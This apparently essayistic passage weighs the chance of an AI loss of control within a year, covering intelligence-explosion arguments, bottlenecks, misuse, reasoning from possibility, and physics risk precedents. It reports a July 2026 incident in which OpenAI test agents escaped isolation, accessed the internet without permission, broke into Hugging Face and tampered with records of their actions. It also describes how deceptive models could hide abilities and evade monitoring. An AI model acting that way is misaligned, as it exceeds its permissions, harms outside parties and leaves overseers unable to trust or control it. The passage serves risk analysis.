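Inside the companies, AI's share of the research has risen even more abruptly. Anthropic reports that the proportion of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If it kept rising by five percentage points a month, it would reach 100% in late 2027, though the last tasks are likely to be the hardest. At OpenAI, agents worked 3.1 days in mid-August for every day that a person worked. But someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful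 tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and the agents did very little high-level planning. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that AI's ability to assist with research does not yet mean it can keep improving itself without people.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the loop would sustain itself if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Staff at Anthropic had reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out at 9% a point over the 16 points between an early 2025 model and a recent one. The loop therefore does not sustain itself yet, and the true gap is wider, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But the gain per point is probably rising.

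Researchers disagree about how much a boost to staff productivity speeds up overall progress. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the overall pace would take a roughly fortyfold boost, about ten times the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement at about fivefold. If Redwood is right, the companies might plausibly achieve a boost within a year that would shorten the timetable considerably.

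Agents have also improved quickly at ordinary paid work outside research. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index*. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. The best agent still fails at most of the projects, and in a takeover it would also face people trying to stop it.

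In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report judged that AI could not yet cause a loss of control. AI now does far more of the companies' research than it did then, but the judgment may still be correct, since no system has shown that it can carry out a long plan against determined opposition.

### Why the loop might stall

A million automated researchers would have to share the same computers for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs and the rest on experiments. If useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that better software alone cannot cause an explosion, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. More efficient algorithms would not solve this problem, because they reduce the computing needed for training runs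 and experiments in the same proportion. The historical estimates of r are also suspect because they come from years when computing power was growing very quickly, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from the extra computing power. Pachocki himself regards new algorithms largely as discoveries his field made while moving to bigger computers.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes two further ways an intelligence explosion could stall, because it needs AI to become both cheaper to run and able to do more kinds of task. If AI only becomes cheaper to run, a company gets more automated researchers, but they all end up waiting for people to finish the tasks that AI can't do. If AI only becomes able to do more kinds of task, the company has to spread the same computing power over all of them.

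Those who expect an explosion reply that researchers can often predict from small experiments what will work at a large scale, and that better researchers would predict more accurately and waste fewer experiments. Computing power will also keep growing, since the total stock of AI chips has been more than tripling each year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands of artificial researchers would have a negligible effect. That seems right, but Christiano's timetable requires much more than a non-negligible effect. The timetable has two months to spare, so a bottleneck that doubled the length of the explosive stage would push a takeover into the following year.

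Other critics doubt that the loop leads to superintelligence at all. Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody has any idea how to create superintelligent machines, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. LeCun has argued for years that models trained mainly on text lack a working understanding of the physical world and cannot plan well in it. If they are right that language models lack something superintelligence requires, using these models to automate research might only produce better language models.

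Some supporters of the explosion argument accept part of this. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may advance rapidly in narrow fields such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but improve much less at messier work. Pachocki says current methods improve easily measured skills faster than others.

But finding a missing ingredient is a research problem, which automated researchers might solve. Methods also change. In 2023, OpenAI found that it could train models to reason at length before answering, and much of the recent progress comes from that discovery. Newport also complains that talk of self-improvement lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details. This was often true in the past, but it does not fairly describe the work by Ord or by Cunningham and colleagues. Their equations cannot refute his main claim, however, because they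 only calculate what would follow if AI could take over the research. Pachocki has a "strong expectation" that progress will continue into self-improvement, but he bases it on internal results that outsiders cannot check.

Newport could be right about the next twelve months even if the scenarios he calls fairy tales are possible. Automated researchers might find whatever AI systems still lack, but that would take time, and the twelve months leave very little to spare.

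### What happened in July 2026

Part of Christiano's last step has already occurred on a small scale. OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents found a way to communicate, accessed the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and obtained private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. METR's investigation found that about 700 agents took part in the six-day attack and that the whole group exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Der Spiegel (2026) reports that nobody discovered the break-in for several days.

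OpenAI and two outside research groups published their findings in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The rogue activity may have been more extensive than they found. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cites reporting that the company gave the outside groups data for only one week. He also cites researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's.

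The incident shows that present-day agents can cooperate in large numbers, evade supervision and break into another company's systems, all against the intentions of the people running them. They can also go unnoticed for days, even at a company with strong reason to watch them. The investigators found that the agents broke in to cheat on a hacking test that people had set, so the incident does not show that they seek power. According to Pachocki, they also kept to one limit by not trying to manipulate people. Newport blames OpenAI, which in his view removed the restrictions from ordinary agents and ran them with poor containment. His explanation is compatible with Christiano's concern, because misalignment still explains what the agents did with the opportunity that negligence gave them.

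It was also easy to reverse. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, later restored it with more restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.

### The two clocks

Two dates matter in a takeover. One is the day after which people can no longer regain control, and the other is the day when large numbers of people die, if that happens at all. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander calls the first the "point of no return" and defines it as the point where people would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. The AI might be able to kill everyone immediately, or it might control so much of the government and economy that people could not organise to change course.

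An AI could pass the point of no return within a year even if the deaths came later. To reach that point, it would mainly need access to computers and influence over people, both of which it can get by sending information. To kill most of humanity, it would also need physical means, and to outlast the people who maintain it (one of RAND's four capabilities), it would need robots that can do their jobs. Building all this could take many years, but an AI that nobody could stop would have that time. Daily life might continue as usual after the point of no return, with nobody killed for a decade. Christiano's 4% would count passing that point as the catastrophe, whereas an estimate of extinction within a year would not.

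Economists often object that new technology spreads slowly. After personal computers became invaluable for most jobs, it took about 20 years for most jobs to use them. A superintelligence could not speed up every laboratory experiment, supply chain or planning dispute. Local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. An AI would also have few means of taking over if nobody had put it in charge of anything.

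This is a very good reason to expect the second clock to run slowly. It is a weaker reason to expect the same of the first, because an AI would not have to reach every office and farm to take control. A few companies have the most capable systems and use them before anyone else does. Alexander thinks the quickest way to the point of no return would be an AI so persuasive that people chose not to stop it, which might happen before AI had spread widely. Still, nobody has shown that such persuasion is possible, and he does not expect events to move that fast. He gives only a 25% chance that the point of no return will come within three years of AI that can do 90% of office and other knowledge work.

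A related objection is that as long as AI needs human technicians for maintenance, people could in principle stop any AI by staying at home. *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, agrees that AI systems working against their developers could not survive today without human help, though it expects this to change. But staying at home would work only if people knew something was wrong and could agree to act, which is also why dictators can stay in power while depending on farmers and electricians. After the point of no return, the AI's need for workers would only slow the second clock.

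### Misuse has a different clock

People could use AI as a weapon before any intelligence explosion, once a model helps them enough. The time it then takes depends mostly on their own work and on how fast the harm spreads. A disease can spread very fast. Most deaths from the 1918 influenza came within a few months. Chan and colleagues point out that viruses copy themselves, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. If today's models provide enough help, an attack that kills a million people could happen within a year without any further progress in AI.

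The best experiment on this question suggests that the models of mid-2025 gave beginners little help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices attempt a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory, randomly assigning them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. About 5% of those with AI completed the whole set, compared with about 7% of those without, a difference that was not significant. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but this might have been luck. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also did not test trained biologists, who would be more dangerous to begin with.

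The models have improved a great deal since then, and their developers are more worried. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as having reached the lower of the company's two danger thresholds for biology, which covers help with existing kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In November, the company judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers new kinds. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden leap. In August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities, the most serious level in its own system, and moved work on the model to more secure environments.

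Precautions like these apply only to a company's own models. Anyone can download open models and run them without the developer's safeguards. In May 2026, open models were about four months behind the best closed ones, according to an estimate that Chan and colleagues cite. If that gap holds, abilities that Anthropic and OpenAI now guard will be freely available well before the year is over.

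## What follows from the fact that something cannot be ruled out?

No known law of nature prevents an AI catastrophe, and the steps that Christiano describes would fit into twelve months if nearly all of them went quickly. So nobody can rule out an irreversible loss of control in the coming year, but this shows only that the probability is above zero. A fair coin could also land heads a hundred times in a row, though the chance is less than one in a million trillion trillion.

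If an event could either happen or not happen without contradiction, we can almost never rule out either outcome. For example, nobody can rule out an AI catastrophe in the coming year, or a year without one.

Intelligence agencies have long struggled with such phrases. In 2007 the American agencies wrote "We cannot rule out that Iran has acquired from abroad" a nuclear weapon or the material for one (quoted in Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs, 2007). An official reading this could not tell whether they meant one chance in three or one in ten thousand. Sherman Kent had already addressed the problem in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). He wrote that if the evidence takes an analyst 90% of the way to a conclusion, the analyst needs a qualifier that shows it. "Cannot be ruled out" does not meet this standard, because it applies equally to a 90% case and a negligible one.

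### Possibility as a reason to act

People nevertheless argue directly from possibility to action. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls this a "mere possibility argument". In its negative form, the argument is that A can lead to B, and B should not happen, so we should not do A. Hansson was writing about nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. Its critics feared mind-control implants and machines that would copy themselves until they replaced humanity, while its most enthusiastic supporters expected it to revive frozen bodies. Nobody could assign a meaningful probability to any of these outcomes.

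The mere possibility of harm is sometimes reason enough not to do something. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone warns him that it might be loaded. He has no reason to think it is, but he should obviously listen, because he gains almost nothing by pulling the trigger. By contrast, tiny devices that carry drugs to diseased organs may turn out to be toxic after years of use, but they may also cure people better than any existing treatment. The mere possibility of harm is no reason to ignore the mere possibility of benefit.

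Such arguments are also unlimited in number. Almost anything we do might start a quarrel that ends in a war, and so might doing nothing. Hansson therefore proposes two tests. In the test of alternative effects, we check whether the same action could have an opposite result that is at least as plausible and important. In the test of alternative causes, we check whether the feared result is just as plausible without the action.

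Suppose someone argues that companies should stop developing AI because it could cause an irreversible loss of control within a year. This argument easily passes the test of alternative causes, because people cannot lose control to systems that nobody builds. An argument based on a pandemic that kills a million people does less well, because one could also arise naturally. The test of alternative effects is harder to pass, because AI might also help to prevent another catastrophe, for instance by designing a vaccine in time. If all we know is that both outcomes are possible, we have no reason either to stop or to carry on. Hansson notes that an equally urgent opposite possibility defeats the original argument but does not prove the reverse. To decide, we need evidence about AI that shows one outcome is more plausible than the other.

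Hansson also warns against choosing only the possibilities that suit us. Supporters and critics of nanotechnology each saw how uncertain the other side's predictions were but played down the uncertainty of their own.

### Uncertainty as a reason for calm

It is just as much a mistake to find ignorance reassuring. Scott Alexander accused the economist Tyler Cowen of this in 2023, though Cowen's position was more careful than the accusation suggests. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) argues that nobody at the start of printing or of the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come, and that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is pretty unlikely. He still expects great upheavals, and he supports work on alignment and has funded some of it. His main reason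 for going ahead with AI is that the long stability Americans are used to will end anyway, and a country that refuses AI may get the chaos without the benefits. The episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) adds that the worriers are too willing to give the state power over a risk that is far from certain.

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Marginal Revolution, Cowen's blog), Alexander describes the fallacy as concluding that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, we would have no idea what would happen, but we would still worry.

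Alexander then looks for a better argument in Cowen's essay and considers two, but finds problems with both. First, Cowen may mean that things hardly ever kill humanity, so we need strong evidence before we expect AI to do it. Alexander replies that this depends on what we compare AI with. No major invention has killed everyone, but by his account each more intelligent human species wiped out the one before it. The comparison with human species is weak, since the older ones partly evolved into the newer ones, but he uses it only to show how much depends on the comparison we choose. Second, Cowen might mean that extinction is just one of very many possible futures. But we can divide futures as finely as we like, and inventing a hundred reasons why the aliens might be friendly does not make it more likely that they are.

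Cowen's claim about specific scenarios can be true without making a catastrophe unlikely. Suppose there are a hundred scenarios, each with a 1% chance, and thirty of them end in loss of control. Each is unlikely, but the chance of losing control is 30%. His comparison of going ahead with holding back is a better argument, and one Hansson would recognise. But to make that comparison we need some idea of the risk on each side, and we can't get that from agnosticism.

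Cowen's agnosticism is also less persuasive over twelve months. He says that people can predict the short-term effects of new technology, though imperfectly. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen* points out that engineers can predict that a particular reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to civilization. A claim about next year's AI systems is more like the engineers' prediction.

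Ignorance alone doesn't produce a probability, whether alarming or comforting. Alexander is therefore also wrong to say that we should give a statement a probability of 50% if we are totally uncertain about it. Someone who knew nothing about AI would have to give 50% to each of three statements, which add up to 150%: that it will kill everyone, that it will kill some people, and that it will kill nobody. Alexander says his own figure for extinction, 33%, came from long thought about the subject.

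### What makes a possibility credible?

A disaster that has never happened becomes credible when someone can describe how it would happen, when smaller events of the same kind have occurred, and when people have looked for something that would prevent it and found nothing. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg give the example of dropping a pencil. We can't prove that this won't destroy the world, but it has no plausible mechanism for doing so, and disaster seems just as likely to follow from *not* dropping the pencil, so the two worries cancel out.

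The case for an AI catastrophe is much stronger than the case for the pencil on all three counts. Christiano has described a mechanism, although its last step, from superintelligence to a takeover, is the vaguest. The July break-in at Hugging Face was a precursor, though it provides little evidence about whether such agents could keep power against determined opposition. RAND's researchers found no physical barrier that blocks every route. The best barrier anyone has found for the next twelve months is the shortage of time.

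Hansson has suggested further signs that a possibility deserves serious attention: novelty, effects without limits in space or time, and interference with complex systems in balance. Advanced AI is new, people can copy it around the world, and an irreversible loss of control would by definition be permanent.

None of this gives us a number, and some people think we should not talk about probabilities without objective statistics. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers them with the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which was launched in 1986 despite warnings from engineers and broke apart. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either. Imprecise and contested estimates are common in risk management, and we have to use them whenever doing nothing is itself a choice. This is a fair reply, but the evidence of danger was stronger for Challenger than it is for AI. The engineers had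 seen damage on earlier flights to the kind of seal that failed, which is a much closer precursor to the shuttle's loss than a break-in is to a takeover.

### Does a 1% chance suffice?

The philosopher Richard Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, tries to get from uncertainty to action with as few assumptions as he can. His argument, published in January, has four premises:

1. Humanity will develop superintelligence sooner or later, and reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance that this happens within five years.
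2. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would long survive it.
3. Even if AI improves gradually, people might gradually lose power to it.
4. We should not neglect credible near-term risks of disempowerment or extinction, and a 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that we can't be confident of surviving is such a risk.

He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautionary measures. His argument goes beyond mere possibility because it includes a probability. But the 1% is the chance that superintelligence arrives, not the chance of a catastrophe, so readers who quote the argument as "a 1% risk of extinction is enough" misstate it. If superintelligence had a one in ten chance of ending human control, the chance of that outcome would be 0.1% for the whole decade.

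The sharpest objections came from the comments, where a reader posting as fergusq rejected the 1% figure. He argued that any single decade, out of all possible ones, has far less than a 1% chance of producing superintelligence, and that language models lack abilities it would need, such as working out what they can't do and then learning it efficiently. He compared today's excitement to that of the 1840s, when Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of Charles Babbage's planned computer. It took another hundred years for anyone to build a general-purpose electronic computer.

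Chappell replied that superintelligence is more likely in a decade of startling progress and worried experts than in a decade picked at random. He also accepted that Lovelace's contemporaries should have been about 99% sure of hitting an obstacle, which still leaves a 1% chance. I. J. Good's machine may be much further off than Christiano thinks, but putting its probability far below 1% requires near certainty that current methods are irrelevant to it. It was already hard to be that certain in January, and it became harder over the following months as AI took over more of the companies' own research.

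Another commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, objected that nobody could ever refute such a claim. Suppose one person gives superintelligence a 2% chance of arriving within a decade and another gives it 0.002%. If it doesn't arrive, both can say they were right, because both thought it very unlikely. Small probabilities do have this weakness, but the sceptic's estimate has it as much as Chappell's. Bouchard also asked whether we should give Hinduism more than a 1% chance of being true, since over a billion people believe it and the stakes are enormous. David Mathers replied that supernatural beliefs conflict with science, whereas advanced AI would break no known scientific law and serious companies are trying to build it. His reply works, but it relies on evidence about AI, so the high stakes aren't enough to support the argument on their own.

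Finally, fergusq said that AI risk is neither neglected nor tractable, because companies and governments already take it seriously and nobody can do useful research on a technology that doesn't exist. This might be a good reason for a donor to give additional money to other causes, but it doesn't mean society should ignore the risk. The claim about research is also out of date, since researchers can now study agents that escape from their test environments.

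Chappell only set out to answer people who think AI safety isn't worth discussing, and his argument succeeds at that. He doesn't specify what form the precautions should take. A 1% chance may well justify an investigation, but whether it justifies stopping AI development depends on what we would lose by stopping and on the rule we use to choose between options.

### How likely is the argument itself to be wrong?

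Scientists sometimes claim to have ruled out a disaster or shown that its probability is tiny. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains why we should not simply adopt such estimates. A calculation gives the probability of disaster assuming the reasoning behind it is sound, which it may not be.

Call the catastrophe X, and let A mean that the argument is sound. If X happens, the argument is either sound or flawed, so:

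P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Writing P(X|A) for the probability of X given A, we get:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Suppose we also think there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 1% if it did. The chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is then 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the report's figure. Even if the report had called the disaster impossible, our estimate would still be one in 100,000.

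The formula also applies to alarming arguments. Suppose an argument implies a 50% chance of catastrophe, we think it is 20% likely to be sound, and we put the risk at 0.1% if it is not. The total risk is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 0.8, or about 10%.

| Argument | Probability if sound | Chance of a flaw | Probability if flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring, Ord and colleagues' own example | 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | About 1 in a million |
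| Reassuring, with a higher risk if flawed | 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 1% | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Alarming | 50% | 80% | 0.1% | About 10% |
| Alarming, and much less likely to be sound | 50% | 98% | 0.1% | About 1% |

When an argument concludes that a risk is very low, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. Doubting an argument that the risk is high doesn't make the risk negligible, because nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is right. If the argument implies a 50% risk, someone who gives it only a one-in-five chance of being right still faces a 10% risk. But nobody should discount Christiano's 4% for doubt in this way, because it is an all-things-considered estimate and should already include his doubts about his own reasoning.

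Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. The share with serious flaws is probably higher, since many wrong papers escape retraction. Hospital staff get about 1 or 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. An argument can fail because its theory, model or calculation is wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old using a theory that left out heating by radioactivity, which nobody yet knew about. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

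Extra uncertainty could lower an estimate of 50% as easily as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. If Ord and his co-authors had a 90% chance of being wrong, and the report's estimate of one in a billion were right in that case, their revised estimate of one in a million would fall only to about one in ten million.

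The risk if the argument is flawed is the hardest number to find. A flaw in a safety argument does not mean the danger is real. In 1999, physicists calculated that the chance of a new American collider creating a form of matter that would consume the Earth was below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each would give it a 0.3% chance of being wrong. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been around to observe anything else. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

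### Setting fire to the sky

The builders of the atomic bomb were the first people who had to rule out the end of the world by calculation. The danger was that a nuclear explosion could heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, releasing energy that would ignite the surrounding air and spread the reaction across the planet. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, thought it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run that risk.

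Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the case against atmospheric ignition in 1946, a year after the first nuclear test. The fire can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses energy, mostly as radiation from its electrons. Where they were unsure of a quantity, they chose the most dangerous value, and the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. But they acknowledged "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" and called for more work. Teller had already told a colleague that the risk was greater before the first test, when the conclusions required longer extrapolations from known facts.

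In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood repeated the calculation and reached the same answer for the air and the oceans. To ignite the oceans, someone would need to increase the water's concentration of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, twentyfold and then set off a 20-million-megaton bomb. Ignition can be ruled out about as firmly as anything can, because the argument depends on a simple balance of energy, its assumptions overstate the danger, and different people have checked it.

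In 1954, physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, tested a hydrogen bomb known as Castle Bravo. They predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of one kind of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. They were experts in a hard science and knew the stakes, so we can't attribute their mistake to carelessness about the danger.

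### Black holes and white dwarfs

The Large Hadron Collider raised a similar fear in 2008. Under some theories, it could create microscopic black holes, and critics worried that one might swallow the Earth. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, answered with several arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it failed.

They began with the standard view that such black holes would evaporate almost instantly. If they did not evaporate, most would carry an electric charge. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Earth for billions of years, sometimes with more energy than the collider can produce. Any charged black holes made by these collisions would have stopped inside the Earth, yet the Earth has survived.

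This argument doesn't cover a stable, neutral black hole. A cosmic ray would produce one that flew straight through the Earth, but the collider's head-on collisions might produce one slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap. So the two physicists looked at white dwarfs, dead stars dense enough to stop even fast neutral black holes. Neutron stars are denser, but according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), their magnetic fields could slow cosmic rays too much for a fair comparison. Eight known white dwarfs had the right mass, age and magnetic field.

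A trapped black hole's growth rate depends on the distance below which gravity behaves as if space had extra dimensions. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun dies. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have destroyed the white dwarfs long ago. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every case. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no risk "of any significance whatsoever".

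They published no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that at an Oxford conference Mangano put it at less than 10⁻⁴⁰, which is a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one. Nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake. Ord and colleagues calculated that if we accept at most 1,000 expected deaths out of 6.5 billion people, and the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster if it is flawed must be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without further argument.

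I think such a low figure is defensible. The Earth would be in danger only if our understanding of physics were wrong in a very particular way, with black holes that form, survive, lose their charge, stay trapped and grow quickly, while leaving eight stars intact. I also agree that having several independent arguments matters more than the tiny number, because a second argument reduces the chance that every argument fails. Getting an even smaller probability from the first argument doesn't reduce that chance.

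Nobody can make an argument like this about AI, because we have no record of a comparable process occurring in nature. Astronomers have found no planet taken over by an AI, but this is little reassurance when they have found no other inhabited planet at all. A good safety record is also weaker evidence for AI than for particle collisions. Protons all behave alike, whereas a new AI model differs from the last one in exactly the abilities that matter for safety, and it may behave differently when it detects a test.

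One could still argue in layers that the system lacks the ability to take over, that it wouldn't want to if it could, and that its developers would stop it if it tried. But a model that could deceive its developers might undermine all three layers at once, by hiding its abilities, appearing well aligned and avoiding their monitoring. The layers would then be much less independent than those in Giddings and Mangano's argument.

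### How AI companies use the phrase

In May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. The company's rules require these safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 was such a model, but applied the safeguards because it "could not rule out the need" for them.

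In the strict sense, no company could rule this out for any model. Yet Anthropic kept the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at the lower level of protection, so by "rule out" it evidently meant that tests showed a model to be comfortably below the threshold. Opus 4 no longer had that margin. It did clearly better than an earlier model on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic adds that evaluations take longer as models approach a threshold, so waiting for a firm answer before adding the protection would have meant either delaying the release or releasing the model without it.

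Anthropic's response was limited. Other AI models screened what users and Opus 4 wrote and blocked a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. The company offered rewards to people who found ways around the filter, and vetted organisations could apply for exemptions. Further measures, such as requiring two people to authorise sensitive actions, made it harder for criminals to steal the model. If Opus 4 turned out not to need these protections, Anthropic could remove them. In the meantime they would use some extra computing and annoy some biologists with legitimate questions. These drawbacks were small enough that the company could reasonably act before it was sure the protections were needed.

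The arrangement depends heavily on trust, because the same company writes the rules, runs the tests and decides when a doubt is serious enough. Anthropic also said it *had* ruled out the need for the next level, Level 4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the company promised in 2023 to define Level 4 by the time it reached Level 3, but that its current policy contained no public definition. A spokesperson replied that a later version of the policy had replaced the 2023 one. That may settle whether Anthropic broke its own rules, but outsiders still did not know what safeguards Level 4 would require and had to rely on the company's judgment that Opus 4 did not need them.

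## How is a probability for the next year worked out?

Christiano described his 4% as a subjective judgment, so there is no calculation to check. An estimate for the next year can start from a forecast for a longer period, the record so far, or an opinion about what would have to go wrong. The arithmetic for turning any of these into a yearly probability is simple, but the answer depends heavily on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

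### From a decade to a year

Suppose an event has a probability P of happening within n years. Suppose also that it has the same chance, h, in every year that it has not yet happened. This chance is called the hazard rate. To get through n years safely, we have to get through each of them, so (1 − h)^n = 1 − P, and therefore:

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

Hubinger's 10% over ten years becomes 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05% a year. Dividing 10% by ten gives almost the same answer, but this method fails for large probabilities. A 90% chance over ten years works out at 21% a year, while dividing by ten gives 9%. If Yampolskiy's 99.99% covered a century, it would be 8.8% a year, only about twice Christiano's 4%.

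The formula also shows that Christiano expects the risk to rise. A constant 4% a year would give 1 − 0.96³, or 11.5%, over three years, but he said 15%. His figures give a 96% chance of surviving the first year and an 85% chance of surviving all three, so the chance of surviving the last two after surviving the first is 0.85 / 0.96, or 88.5%. If those two years are equally dangerous, the risk in each is about 5.9%. Calculating the first-year risk from his three-year figure alone, at a constant rate, would give 5.3%, about a third higher than his 4%.

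On a rough calculation, Christiano and Hubinger could hold the same view, though nothing they have published shows that they do. If the risk of losing control stayed at 4% a year, the total over a decade would be 34%. If a third of those cases killed everyone, the chance of extinction would be about 11%, which fits Hubinger's "more than 10%".

### Risks that change from year to year

A constant rate is a sensible assumption for asteroid strikes because the conditions that produce them change little from one year to the next. AI systems change much more, so the rate for an AI catastrophe may change too. The table shows three invented paths for that rate, all of which fit Hubinger's estimate.

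| How the risk develops | First year | Tenth year | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 1.05% | 1.05% | 10% |
| Starts low and grows by half every year | 0.1% | 3.8% | 11% |
| High for three years, then low | 3% | 0.2% | 10% |

Someone who thinks superintelligence is far off but getting closer might choose the growing risk. The early peak suits someone who thinks the danger lies in the transition to superintelligence, after which people will either have secured control or lost it. The chance of catastrophe in the first year is thirty times higher with the early peak than with the growing risk, although the totals for the decade are almost the same. We can therefore infer very little about next year from a ten-year estimate unless the forecaster also says how the risk is spread over the decade.

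### Why the early tail matters more than the median

Forecasters usually summarise their views on AI progress with a median, the date by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, for example, was mid-2028. But the probability of a catastrophe in the next twelve months depends on the early tail, the small part of the probability that falls on the earliest dates. If a catastrophe requires six months of explosive progress after AI research is automated, the automation has to happen within about six months for the catastrophe to occur within the year.

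Two forecasters can agree that the median date for automated research is 24 months away and still disagree widely about the chance that it will come within six months. Suppose the first thinks that each month, if it has not arrived already, automation has the same chance of arriving. The six-month chance is then 16%. If the second expects the date to follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of nine months, the chance is only 2.3%. The first forecaster's probability is seven times as high, which gives that forecaster more reason to worry about the coming year. Even if the first forecaster moved the median back by a whole year, the six-month chance would fall only to 11%.

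A newspaper would probably report the change in the median as a big shift and miss the sevenfold difference. Forecasters could prevent this by giving their probabilities for the next six and twelve months alongside the median. Christiano did something like this when he gave superintelligence a one-in-three chance within a year.

Forecasters are probably least reliable in the tails, where they have had the least practice, so any probability they give there should carry a warning. It should still be included, because readers will otherwise guess it from the median.

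The probability also depends on which event is being forecast. Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has a question about "weakly general" AI. Its criteria include passing a version of the Turing test, doing well on a school mathematics exam and learning an old video game. A system could meet them all without being able to automate AI research, so a 10% chance that such a system arrives this year does not imply a 10% chance that an intelligence explosion begins.

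### What four quiet years tell us

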